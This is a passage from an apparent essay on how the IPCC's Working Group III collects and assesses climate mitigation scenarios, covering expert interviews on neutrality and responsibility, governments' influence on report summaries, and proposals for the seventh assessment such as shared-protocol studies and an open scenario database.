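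The interviews suggest that the information is missing partly because of how the IPCC tries to stay neutral, and not only because of the models. All 18 experts thought that the IPCC had informed policy without prescribing it. They said it did this partly by discussing options and consequences while avoiding the topic of responsibility, including which actors emit the gases, and partly by starting from goals that governments had already adopted. So the experts saw leaving out responsibility as part of being neutral, although it hides the question that divides rich and poor countries. Starting from adopted goals is also close to the arrangement that Edenhofer and Kowarsch rejected, since it gives nobody a reason to reconsider the goal.

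The 18 interviewees were a small and unbalanced group. The interviewers contacted about 60 experts, and two-thirds didn't take part. Only three of the 18 came from the Global South, compared with 35% of the experts on the sixth assessment. Experts from poorer countries might well have said more about responsibility.

Governments have some control over the IPCC's account of the tradeoffs, as well as over the choice among them. When they met to approve a summary for the fifth assessment, the draft referred to both 1.5°C and 2°C. The United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines from a diagram of climate risks so that it would look scientifically neutral. Governments couldn't do this if they had no part in writing or approving the report, but they would probably pay less attention to it. Brown and Havstad argue in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority,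 and Climate Policy* that a public institution like science can't avoid a tradeoff between its authority and its autonomy.

### Proposals for the seventh assessment

As the IPCC prepares its seventh assessment, Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that it "arguably faces an identity crisis." Past Working Group III authors have proposed two quite different changes to how the IPCC collects scenarios, and Nappo's study, published in March, treats both as open questions.

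Peters and colleagues suggested in 2023 that teams should answer agreed questions under shared rules, as climate physicists already do for Working Group I. A central body would oversee the work, one set of studies would deal with equity, and teams could still submit their own scenarios. The central body could fill the most obvious gaps by requiring every storyline to appear. But its members would decide which questions mattered, and critics could again ask, as they did in 2005, whether the people assessing the scenarios should have so much influence over them.

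Pirani and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the IPCC should open its database to researchers while it is still collecting scenarios, and let them check and standardize the entries. Researchers could then spot what was missing, although nothing would require them to supply it. Nappo's main worry is that teams could see one another's results and adjust their own. At present they submit without seeing the rest of the database, so when many of them find that emissions must fall quickly, their agreement is evidence, even though the models have some common origins.

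The IPCC could avoid most of that problem by publishing only the number of scenarios received for each combination of storyline and warming limit, and withholding the results until the deadline. A team would learn that almost nobody had modeled a 2°C limit in a world of regional rivalry, but not what other teams had found. Someone would still have to choose the categories to count, and a table sorted by storyline and temperature wouldn't show that few scenarios recorded who paid.
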